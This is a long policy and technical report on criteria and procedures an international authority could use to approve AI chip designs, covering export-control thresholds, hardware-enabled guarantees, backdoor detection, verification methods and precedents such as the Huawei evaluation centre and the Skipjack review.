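No state or international body has agreed criteria for approving an AI chip's design. But regulators and researchers have proposed standards for related purposes, and an authority could adapt four kinds: limits on performance, functions a chip must have, features it must not have, and ethical standards. One test of a standard is whether two competent reviewers, working separately from the same files, would reach the same answer. If they would not, applicants could not predict decisions, and a state that was refused could plausibly blame politics. A standard must also relate to danger, because reviewers can agree on a number that has little to do with it.

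### Performance limits

Performance limits do best on this test. Two engineers who know which computing units will be active should calculate the same total processing performance (TPP). The difficulty is choosing what to limit, as the United States found with its first controls on AI chips.

In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence to export to China any chip whose arithmetic reached 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same speed for AI arithmetic but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both new chips were legal to export because they met only one of the two conditions.

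| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Within the October 2022 controls? | Within the October 2023 controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,830 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,830 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower links were a fairly small handicap. Link speeds include traffic in both directions, so an H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second and an H800 can send 200. Sending a 20-gigabyte model update therefore takes about 0.04 seconds on the H100 and 0.1 seconds on the H800, and engineers can hide part of the delay by having the chip calculate while it sends. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

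In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about links and applied its strictest controls to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop companies from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. The new limits covered both the A800 and the H800.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the 2023 limits covered the relevant chips, because widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. The smuggling suggests that the limits caught chips people wanted, but Nvidia continued to design chips to fit under them. Its next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which lighter restrictions began for a chip of its density. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training, but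 it could read its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. With a model that takes up 70 gigabytes, it could produce up to 57 fragments of text a second for a single user, compared with the H100's 48.

Designers would likewise treat any limit the authority published as a target. This is harmless if the limit is in the right place, because the authority is then content for chips just below it to be made. The A800 and the H20 show that the right place is hard to find when a chip has several kinds of speed and each matters for a different task.

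### Required functions

The authority could instead approve powerful chips if they had certain safety functions. Researchers have mostly discussed location checks, usage licences and metering.

In the usual design for a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip itself matters mainly because it must keep the key secret, since anyone who copied the key could answer from another country. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that owners could use such checks to show cheaply that they still have their chips, and that reliable checks might make governments less inclined to extend export controls to more countries.

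Designers could combine a usage licence with a meter that counts the chip's operations. The licence would allow a set number of operations, and someone would have to renew it once the chip had used them up. An allowance of 10²¹ operations, for example, would last an H100 about 12 days at its peak 16-bit speed.

Two reviewers would probably agree on whether a design contained a meter, but they might disagree on whether the meter was good enough. For example, the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so the allowance would last only six days if each 8-bit operation counted in full. The authority would have to specify many such details before reviewers could apply the criterion consistently.

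The specification would also have to define the attacker, because an intelligence agency with a laboratory may be able to defeat a meter that a dishonest company could not. Ansari distinguishes commercial attackers, other non-state groups and states, and argues that the standard should be that tampering leaves evidence, not that it is impossible. Inspectors would then check chips for signs of interference, much as nuclear inspectors check seals. This standard is easier to meet than perfect protection, but it works only if inspectors can visit the chips.

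Ansari compares three ways to build a meter: security blocks scattered across the chip, the H100's existing counters, and a separate processor in a sealed enclosure. The enclosure is easier to protect than the scattered blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. A criterion that required only "metering" would allow all three.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious version of the sealed processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe it in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Its main parts are:

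- **A secure enclosure.** It holds one or more AI chips, their memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely.
- **A guarantee processor.** It sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect, encrypt and sign everything that goes in or out.
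- **A ruleset.** This optional part of the firmware could, for example, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the developer included particular safety features.
- **Regular updates.** The guarantee processor could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installed new firmware, perhaps every three months.

Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records to confirm that a developer had trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The power to change the ruleset could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

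This flexibility makes approval harder. Two reviewers could agree that the hardware was sound and still not know what the chip would allow its owner to do a year later. They would also have to assess who held the keys for signing updates. Depending on its owner, the same chip could be used for voluntary reporting or to let several governments block a training run.

There are also distinctions that no ruleset can capture. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in a computer system. The guarantee processor cannot determine whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

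The companion report by Aarne and Petrie lists the definitions that an international body would have to agree before it could require FlexHEGs:

- What is an AI-relevant chip?
- Which chips need FlexHEG functions?
- Should there be exemptions, for example for consumer graphics cards?
- How large can a cluster of chips without FlexHEGs be before it needs extra oversight or becomes illegal?
- What counts as a data centre?

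Aarne and Petrie leave these questions open because the answers depend on the purpose of the agreement, the state of the technology and the risks at the time. They think the questions can be answered, and cite the US definition of a restricted chip as an imperfect but working example. But that definition covers only some of the questions, and the US government could change it without anyone else's consent.

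Reviewers would agree more often if the authority specified the guarantee processor itself. Aarne and Petrie favour open-source components such as OpenTitan, a published design for a security chip, partly because manufacturers' own security modules are often closely tied to the rest of their products. Reviewers would then ask whether an applicant had included the approved component unchanged, and whether any data could enter or leave the AI chip without passing through that component. Both questions have definite answers, although answering the second could take a lot of work.

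### Forbidden features

The obvious rule is to forbid undeclared remote access, meaning any hidden way to read data from the chip, change what it does or switch it off. Two reviewers who found an undocumented command that halted the chip would agree that the design should fail.

Reviewers might disagree about why a command was in the design, because a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a mistake. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, including DES, which dates from the 1970s. The authority could avoid this argument by ignoring intent. Applicants would declare every route for accessing or controlling the chip, and reviewers would refuse any design with an undeclared route until the applicant removed or explained it. This would delay an honest company that had made a mistake, but nobody would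 have to prove that a company had lied.

Declared features are more contentious, because a usage licence can also be used to stop a chip from working. The chip's owner may consider it a kill switch, even if a government that wants to enforce a treaty considers it a safety function. The authority could not require such a function and also forbid every form of remote control. Governments and Nvidia have been arguing about this since 2025.

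### The H20 and the Chip Security Act

In July 2025, soon after the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reported. The regulator also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. In its notice, the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions. It published no technical evidence at the time, and Nvidia denied the accusation.

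Nvidia's chief security officer went further in August, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips have no such features and should not have them, because hackers would find and use them. His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and he blames it for weakening users' trust.

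The post objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and separately to any permanent control that the user cannot override. A reviewer applying the first objection could approve a FlexHEG, since its design would be public and its buyers would know the rules, but one applying the second would have to refuse it if anyone other than the owner could change the ruleset. The authority would need to choose between these tests, and that choice is more political than technical.

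China had no independent way to check Nvidia's denial, which also shows why rival states might want a design review. The post lists independent validation among the proper ways to secure a product. An international review would be one form of that, although Nvidia did not propose one.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering the bill behind China's suspicion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The department would then have had a year to study other mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how illicitly acquired chips worked. The study would have had to consider whether each mechanism might introduce new vulnerabilities, which was Nvidia's main complaint.

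The bill became more flexible as it progressed. An August 2025 amendment text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the first deadline to a year. Another House draft amendment that year would have accepted regular on-site audits or certificates from some American companies as security mechanisms. A House committee approved a substitute version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

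The bill is close to becoming law. By November 2026 the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland says the bill currently requires location tracking or inventory monitoring to prevent chips from being diverted to countries such as China.

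Nvidia has partly changed its position on tracking, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is a small program on the customer's servers, not a tracker or remote switch inside the chip, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties.

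Nvidia can therefore still say it has not built a kill switch. But in its 2025 post, the company defended software tools as optional and under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers.

Neither the tool nor the bill necessarily changes the chip. The original bill allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. If an audit or a program on a server is enough, two chips of the same design could differ in compliance depending on what happens after sale, and reviewers would learn little from the layout. Location would become a design criterion only if the authority required functions that the owner could not remove.

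### Ethical criteria

An ethics board might refuse a chip because making it does too much harm. One possible criterion is a traffic-light label for the emissions from making an electronic device, an idea from a workshop by Arnez-Jordan and colleagues. The label would run from A to E, like the Nutri-Score labels on European food. Two reviewers with the same data and a published formula would give the same grade.

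The design would rarely provide the emissions data. Emissions depend partly on where the factory is and how it gets its electricity, so the same layout could get a B in one country and a D in another. Whether the formula should count emissions per chip or per operation is also contestable. If a new chip causes 50 per cent more emissions in manufacture than the old one but does twice as much arithmetic, its emissions per operation are 25 per cent lower.

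Chemicals are even harder to assess, because reviewers may not know what an ingredient is or have an exposure limit to apply to it. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite a 2020 study of semiconductor workplaces in which a third of the chemical products contained at least one ingredient that the supplier kept secret. Only 29 per cent of the chemical constituents had occupational exposure limits.

The workshop also offers little support for a power to refuse designs. Its 18 experts came mostly from Germany and the rest of Europe, half worked in industry, and few were women. They proposed the label to inform buyers, not to stop production. They also warned that countries that duplicate factories to be independent multiply the industry's use of water and energy. A board that refused chips on environmental grounds could make this worse if the affected countries responded by building factories outside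 its control.

A more unusual reason to reject a design is that the chip might become conscious, and so perhaps able to suffer. The leading theories differ on whether the chip's design affects this. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Functionalists think the right pattern of information processing is enough, whatever the hardware.

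Findlay and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, took a small network of simple on-off units and designed a basic computer that could simulate it perfectly. The two systems performed the same function, but by the measures of integrated information theory, the network formed a unified whole while the computer broke up into small fragments. The researchers conclude that, if the theory is right, a conventional computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the brain's neurons, without having the person's experience.

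A reviewer who accepted this would approve almost any conventional AI chip, whatever its owner ran on it, but might examine neuromorphic chips more closely, because their circuits physically imitate networks of neurons. A functionalist reviewer could not decide from the layout, because the program is chosen later. Both reviewers could be competent, and no measurement of the chip would settle their disagreement.

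Even if everyone accepted integrated information theory, nobody could apply it fully to a real chip. The calculation requires comparing a system's possible states and the ways to divide it into parts, and both numbers grow extremely fast as the system gets larger. Just 300 on-off elements have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors. More than 100 researchers also signed an open letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience. Consciousness may be a good reason to fund research, but an authority could not now fairly reject a design over possible consciousness.

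### Which chips need review?

The authority would need a rule that is easy to apply for deciding which designs to examine closely. Aarne and Petrie suggest a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a register costs little and makes it easier to add oversight later. The authority could similarly require a short declaration for designs above a low threshold and a full review for those above a higher one.

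The threshold for a full review should probably include limits on memory and link speed as well as arithmetic speed. If the authority used only the American TPP limit of 4,800, the H20 would need just a declaration, although it can serve some models faster than the H100. The added limits would require a full review of the H20, but the authority would have to do more reviews.

Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics cards could be exempt, even though the best are almost as powerful for AI as data-centre chips. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if a state or a large company collected enough of them to matter. But reviewers could not apply this exemption consistently if it depended on how the applicant planned to sell the chips, so it would be better to define it by features, such as the absence of fast links between chips. Aarne and Petrie mention game consoles, which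 make it difficult to run arbitrary software, as a model for keeping consumer chips out of large clusters.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof might determine the outcome of more reviews than the criteria. The authority would approve nearly every design if it had to prove that a general-purpose chip would cause harm, but no design could pass if the applicant had to prove that its chip would never cause harm.

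It seems more workable to require the applicant to prove only specific claims about the chip, such as its maximum speed, the presence of the required functions and the full list of access routes. To refuse the design, the authority would have to identify a published criterion that the chip failed. The American foundry rules already work a little like this, since they presume that an advanced chip is restricted until someone supplies the right evidence.

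Hidden features need a different approach, because nobody can fully prove that a large chip contains none. Aarne and Petrie propose that designers explain every choice to experts from the other side, who would look for any that seemed to serve an ulterior motive. This shifts much of the burden to the applicant. Reviewers could also disagree, since engineers often choose one of several equally good options out of habit.

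The authority could also approve a design conditionally. In the transition that Petrie and colleagues imagine, experts investigate suspicious choices, reduce the effect of any flaws and list them for correction in the next generation. Conditional approval would be useful for minor problems but dangerous for serious ones, because the factory could produce millions of chips before the next generation was ready.

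The burden of proof also depends on what happens when a review runs late. For a company that releases a new chip every year or so, a year without a decision would amount to a refusal. The authority would therefore need a deadline and a rule for missed deadlines. Automatic approval would reward applicants who submitted confusing files, while automatic refusal would let any state with influence over the reviewers block a rival's chip by delaying the review.

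### Changes after approval

The criteria would have to change as chips improved. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate their thresholds continually, tightening them if smaller clusters proved dangerous and relaxing them if safeguards worked. Under the Chip Security Act, as introduced, the Commerce Department would assess new mechanisms every year for several years and recommend whether to add them to the requirements.

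Designers may work on a chip for a year or more before tape-out, so frequent changes to the criteria could waste their work. The first American limits lasted only a year before BIS redrew them. The authority could reduce this waste by fixing the criteria for each design when the applicant submitted its architecture, with an exception for urgent dangers. It would also have to decide how long a factory could keep making an old design after the criteria became stricter. Without an end date, a company could avoid new rules indefinitely by continuing to make an approved chip.

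Designs can also change after approval. Nvidia's H200 uses the same kind of processor as the H100 but has more memory and a higher memory speed, 4.8 terabytes a second, with almost the same TPP. If the approval covered only the processor, Nvidia could make the H200 without another review. If it covered the whole package, reviewers would need to look again, but they could check only the memory and anything connected to it. The simplest rule would require applicants to declare every change after approval and reviewers to recheck each criterion the change could affect.

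Firmware is harder to fit into such a rule. A manufacturer that discovers a security flaw needs to fix it at once, so the authority might have to allow urgent updates and examine them afterwards. Other updates could wait for approval, particularly any that changed what the chip reported or who could control it. If a FlexHEG needed new firmware every three months, reviewers would have to examine 20 updates for each approved design over five years.

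## How would reviewers examine a design without taking its secrets?

Reviewers could check few of these criteria from a datasheet alone. To confirm that a meter counts every operation, or that no undeclared command can halt the chip, they would need the hardware description code, the netlist and the layout. These are among the most valuable files a chip company owns. No international body is known to have examined a commercial AI chip in this way. The closest thing to a procedure is an appendix to a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which has not been formally peer reviewed.

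The appendix deals with how a state could come to trust security functions in hardware that a rival supplied. It divides the work into four steps. The owner discloses the design, and the reviewers authenticate it, test it for vulnerabilities, and have any faults fixed or worked around. Baker and colleagues mostly have working data centres in mind, but the same steps suit a design that is still a set of files.

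### What the applicant would submit

A full submission would probably include:

- the architecture and the written specification
- the hardware description code for every block, including blocks licensed from other companies
- the netlist and the layout
- the scripts, settings and software versions that turned the code into the netlist and the netlist into the layout
- the firmware, especially the start-up code that the factory fixes permanently in the chip
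- the applicant's list of every route for accessing or controlling the chip

An applicant may never have seen the code for some of the blocks it licenses, so the vendors of those blocks would have to send the code to the authority directly. This might save work in the long run, because reviewers could examine a popular block once and then only check that later applicants had used the same version.

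The authority would have to ask for the specification to include a list of forbidden behaviours, since reviewers cannot test a design against an unwritten rule. *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, produced by two American research organisations, CCC and SRC, after a 2013 workshop, describes specifications that run to hundreds or thousands of pages. These set out what the chip should do but usually not what it must never do, and the early models are often deliberately vague about security so that engineers keep their freedom.

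### Confirming that the files are the true design

A dishonest applicant could show the reviewers clean code and send the foundry a layout made from different code. Reviewers could rerun the design software and compare the layouts, but Baker and colleagues point out that these programs may give a different result each time because they take shortcuts to save time. The programs also need a lot of computing power. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computers for this purpose, says a single design uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel. Running that many for a week would use between 3.4 million and 16.8 million core-hours. Amazon's figure covers chip-design software in general, so a reviewer's rerun might need less.

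Equivalence checking is more practical. A program takes two descriptions of a circuit, such as the code and the netlist, and tries to prove that they always behave the same way. Chip companies do this routinely, and reviewers could repeat it with their own copy of the software. It helps less with analogue circuits. A designer could, for example, add a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a rare event occurs and eventually flips a switch. Reviewers would have to look for such additions in the layout.

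Once the files agreed, the authority could compute a cryptographic hash of the approved layout, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The foundry would check that its copy of the layout had the same hash before making the masks. Checking the finished chip against the layout is a separate task.

Britain's experience with the Chinese company Huawei shows that this step can fail even when nobody is trying to cheat. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examine its equipment for British telephone networks. The staff could read Huawei's source code, but the networks ran binaries, the machine-readable programs built from that code. Eight years later the staff still could not show that the binaries matched the source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.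 Some of Huawei's tools gave different results depending on the computer's settings. Machines that should have been clean contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could use that version.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes an improvement. For eight product builds during 2020, Huawei supplied code that the centre could link to the deployed product, and it promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain. This progress had taken ten years. AI chip companies probably control their files better, because a mix-up at tape-out can force them to buy a new set of masks. The authority should still require a repeatable build before it accepts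 an application.

### Why an untrusted designer is harder than an untrusted factory

Much of the research on hidden circuits assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. The designer's files then show what the chip should contain, so any difference between the files and the chip is suspicious.

An international review would have to account for the possibility that the designer is dishonest. If the designer writes a hidden function into the code, the design software carries it into the netlist and the layout, and the foundry prints it on the chip. All of these versions match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the hidden function. Reviewers have no clean version of the design to check against, so they have to understand what the circuits do and decide whether each has a good reason to be there. This may also be the more likely form of attack, since CCC and SRC describe hidden circuits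 as harder to insert during manufacture than during design.

Baker and colleagues identify further problems with an untrusted designer. The designer normally holds the keys for signing firmware updates, so someone else would need the power to revoke them. The designer also usually supplies the reference values used to check that a chip is running the right firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create these values together by simulating a correct start-up on a system that keeps each side's data private.

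### Does the chip do anything else?

CCC and SRC found that chip companies mostly check whether a chip does what it was designed to do. The authority would also have to check whether the chip does anything else, and the usual methods are much worse at detecting that.

In simulation, the most familiar method, engineers run the design as a program, feed it inputs and compare the outputs with the specification, sometimes for billions of states. This finds many ordinary errors, because they tend to show up under many different inputs, but it can miss a hidden circuit that responds to only one. If that input is a particular 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. The designer could easily use a 128-bit number instead.

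Engineers measure how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of the code, or of a list of planned situations, that the tests have exercised. But full coverage does not mean they have tried every combination. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that critical bugs escape despite "100% coverage".

Formal verification avoids the problem of rare inputs, because it proves a statement for every state the design can reach. Companies use it to show, for example, that a circuit adds numbers according to the published standard. But it proves only the statements somebody thinks to write. A prover cannot work directly with "there is no secret way to halt the chip", so reviewers would have to name the signal that halts the chip, list everything that is allowed to change it, and use the prover to show that nothing else can.

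Information-flow checks come closer to what the authority needs. Reviewers label a secret, such as an encryption key, and software follows the label through the circuits. Suppose the key enters an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the other input is always 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing, so the label stops there. If the other input can be 1, the label passes through. If the label cannot reach any external connection, reviewers know that no circuit in the design sends the key out, without having to guess what a hidden circuit might look like.

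Some secrets have to affect the output. Encrypted data depends on the key, so a strict check would flag every proper use of encryption. Reviewers would have to allow exceptions, and a designer could hide a leak in one, for instance by placing bits of the key in padding that looks random. A key can also leak through changes in the chip's power consumption, which its code does not describe.

### How much work is it?

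Chip companies already put much of their effort into checking designs. Chen and colleagues cite industry reports that verification may take 80 per cent of design effort. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), based on a survey of 604 people in the industry, estimates that it takes roughly half of project time. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it has an interest in the subject, but even the lower figure means months of checking for a chip that takes a year or more to design.

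Much of this work still misses some errors. Only 5 per cent of respondents who worked on custom chips reported first-silicon success in 2026, compared with 14.4 per cent in 2024, according to the company's announcement, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). First-silicon success means that the first version to come back from the factory needs no redesign before mass production. The survey relies on self-reports, and such a sudden fall may partly reflect who answered. If the figure is even roughly right, reviewers would have to look for a deliberate fault among many accidental ones, and most approved designs would come back for another review after their designers had corrected them.

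Reviewers would not need to repeat all the applicant's work, because some errors, such as one that makes a chip draw too much power, are the applicant's responsibility. Reviewers could reuse the applicant's tests and proofs, rerun a random selection themselves, and spend most of their time on security, which the applicant may have neglected.

Artificial intelligence may reduce the work, although the evidence from 2026 is modest. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated system based on language models to examine one module of the NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The system identified what needed protection, described a possible attack and wrote tests.

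Each request to the module is 50 bits long: 32 bits of data, 16 bits of address and two control bits. None of these bits records whether the sender has permission. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of the 31 test requests to other parts of the accelerator, and the system flagged all 30 as security violations. The other request went to an address that no part used. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module, since a company that used the accelerator in a larger chip might check permissions before requests arrived.

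This is useful work, and an authority would want it done automatically. But the system found a missing check, which is easier to notice than a circuit that someone has tried to hide. The study also does not measure how many known faults in a design the system would miss. In industry, AI is used in verification mainly to find the causes of errors, write tests and measure coverage, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). Chen and colleagues warn that AI also speeds up design, which leaves more to verify. Their workshop was in December 2024, however, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

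### A worked example: the off-switch

The small security blocks that could each shut down part of a chip are a good test of these methods, because they are simple and their purpose is clear. Petrie (2025) explains how one would work in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as directing data left or right.

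The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors, and makes up most of the block. 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

A reviewer would try to prove that one block always obeys four rules:

1. The allowance is zero when the power comes on.
2. The block does its job only while the allowance is above zero.
3. Each time the block does its job, the allowance falls by one.
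4. The allowance rises only when the block accepts a valid licence for its current random number, which it then discards.

Together these rules limit how much anyone can use the block. If the block has accepted *L* licences since it was powered on, each worth *k* operations, and has performed *N* operations, then *N* can never exceed *L* × *k*. The prover shows that this is true at the start, when *N* and *L* are both zero, and that no single step can make it false. It does not have to try every state, which would be impossible because, if the allowance were a 64-bit number, the allowance and the random number alone would have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations.

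The proof depends on assumptions about the parts. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new random number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵. This calculation holds only if the generator is truly random. If the designer had rigged it to produce only 1,000 different numbers, the owner could collect 1,000 licences and reuse them forever. Petrie acknowledges that random number generators are hard to verify and suggests that some blocks use a permanent counter instead. The proof also does not cover an attacker who forges signatures or uses a laser to make the circuit skip a step.

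Even perfect blocks would not make the chip safe, because an owner might find a way to run a program using only circuits that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that every path for calculations and data passes through several blocks. To know that a program could not bypass the blocks, the reviewers would therefore have to examine the whole chip, not just the 0.5 per cent that the blocks make up. The other 99.5 per cent could also contain a circuit that leaked data without affecting any of the blocks.

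Repetition helps a little, because reviewers could prove that one block follows the rules and use equivalence checking on the other 9,999. However, Petrie recommends mixing several designs so that one unexpected weakness does not defeat them all. That would make the chip harder to review, since each design would need its own proof.

### What happens when reviewers find a fault?

Before manufacture, an engineer can correct the code, run the design software again and resubmit the files. This may take weeks if the change disturbs the layout, but nobody has to discard any chips. The options after manufacture are worse. Baker and colleagues list updating the firmware, revoking the chip's keys, checking its use by some other method, and not using the chip. An update cannot correct start-up code that the factory has built permanently into the chip, as Apple discovered with some of its phones, so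 reviewers should examine that code especially closely.

The Huawei centre shows how slow repairs can be once equipment is in use. In 2018 the board and the British operators told Huawei that it could not keep relying on an old operating system. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to fix.

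The centre also found that fixing faults does not necessarily improve the engineering that produces them. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, some of which had also appeared in earlier versions of the same products. Huawei fixed everything the centre reported in 2020, yet the board saw no overall improvement in quality that year. An authority that approved a chip design once its known faults were fixed might therefore approve one with many undiscovered faults.

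Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects it saw in 2018 on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state. This is somewhat reassuring about Huawei's motives but not about the equipment, because a hostile government can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

### Ways to keep a design secret

The applicant would mainly fear that a competitor or a foreign government would obtain the design. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss might be smaller than it seems, since thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading AI chip technology already, but that will do little to reassure a company about its next chip. The timing of the review matters more, because a rival that saw the architecture a year before tape-out could copy ideas into its next product, while one that saw the final layout would have much less time to use it before the chip went on sale.

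| Method | What reviewers could examine | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On-site reading room | Every file, on computers that never leave the building | Reviewers remember what they have read |
| Disclosure of the security part only | The security circuits and their connections | The rest of the chip may bypass them |
| Open security design | A published component, which anyone can inspect | The applicant may connect it wrongly |
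| Confidential computing | Only the results of agreed checks | The computer that runs the checks may be insecure |

The Huawei centre is the best example of a reading room, although it mostly examined software. The British government and Huawei's headquarters both approved its building, and Huawei accepted it as a suitable place to hold all its source code. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff, vetted by the government to the level required of intelligence officers. They could do their core work only inside the building, so the pandemic lockdowns slowed them. But the arrangement lasted for years, the staff found serious problems, and the board could publish its findings in general terms without a confidential annex.

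Huawei accepted the arrangement to keep access to the British market. A company might not accept similar review by an authority whose reviewers included citizens of rival states. The centre's work also depended on decisions made outside Britain. After the United States tightened its rules on chips for Huawei in May 2020, British officials doubted they could still provide enough assurance about some Huawei products and advised operators to stop buying them.

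A much shorter secret review took place in the United States in 1993. The government wanted the public to trust Skipjack, the classified cipher in the Clipper chip, so it invited 11 outside experts to examine it. Six declined. The other five heard a full explanation from the cipher's designer and published their conclusions just over five weeks after their first meeting. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. They also found no significant risk that anyone would break it by a quicker method.

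The panel could work out the first conclusion itself. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the standard cipher of the time. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for Skipjack to become as cheap to break as DES was in 1993. The second conclusion was harder to reach because a full evaluation would have taken many person-years. The panel mainly reviewed the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the cipher, and added some tests with help from NSA staff. Outsiders who relied on the panel therefore also had to trust the NSA.

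The cipher held up reasonably well. After the government published it in 1998, the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of its 32 steps. A more embarrassing flaw was in the data field that was supposed to give the police access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge this field because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. The panel had put off its verdict on that part until a later report. An authority that cleared a chip's encryption without examining the circuits around it could miss a flaw in the same way.

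Smartcard chips go through a more routine kind of review. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, the developer states its security claims and pays a licensed laboratory to test them. For the chips in bank cards and passports, the laboratory usually sees confidential design documents and also attacks finished chips with probes and lasers. A certification body publishes the result, while the design stays secret. Eight European countries originally agreed to recognise one another's certificates, and Italy joined in 2010. Chinese companies can also take part. For example, TÜV (2022) published a certification report on a Huawei product developed in Dongguan.

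Common Criteria shows that competitors will trust the same outside laboratories with their secrets if customers insist on a certificate. The certificate is less convincing as proof that a chip is secure. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found that an attacker with physical access could extract keys from security chips made by Infineon, a German company. Evaluators had missed the weakness for 14 years, through about 80 high-level evaluations. Smartcard chips are also tiny compared with AI chips, and the laboratories test only what the developer claims.

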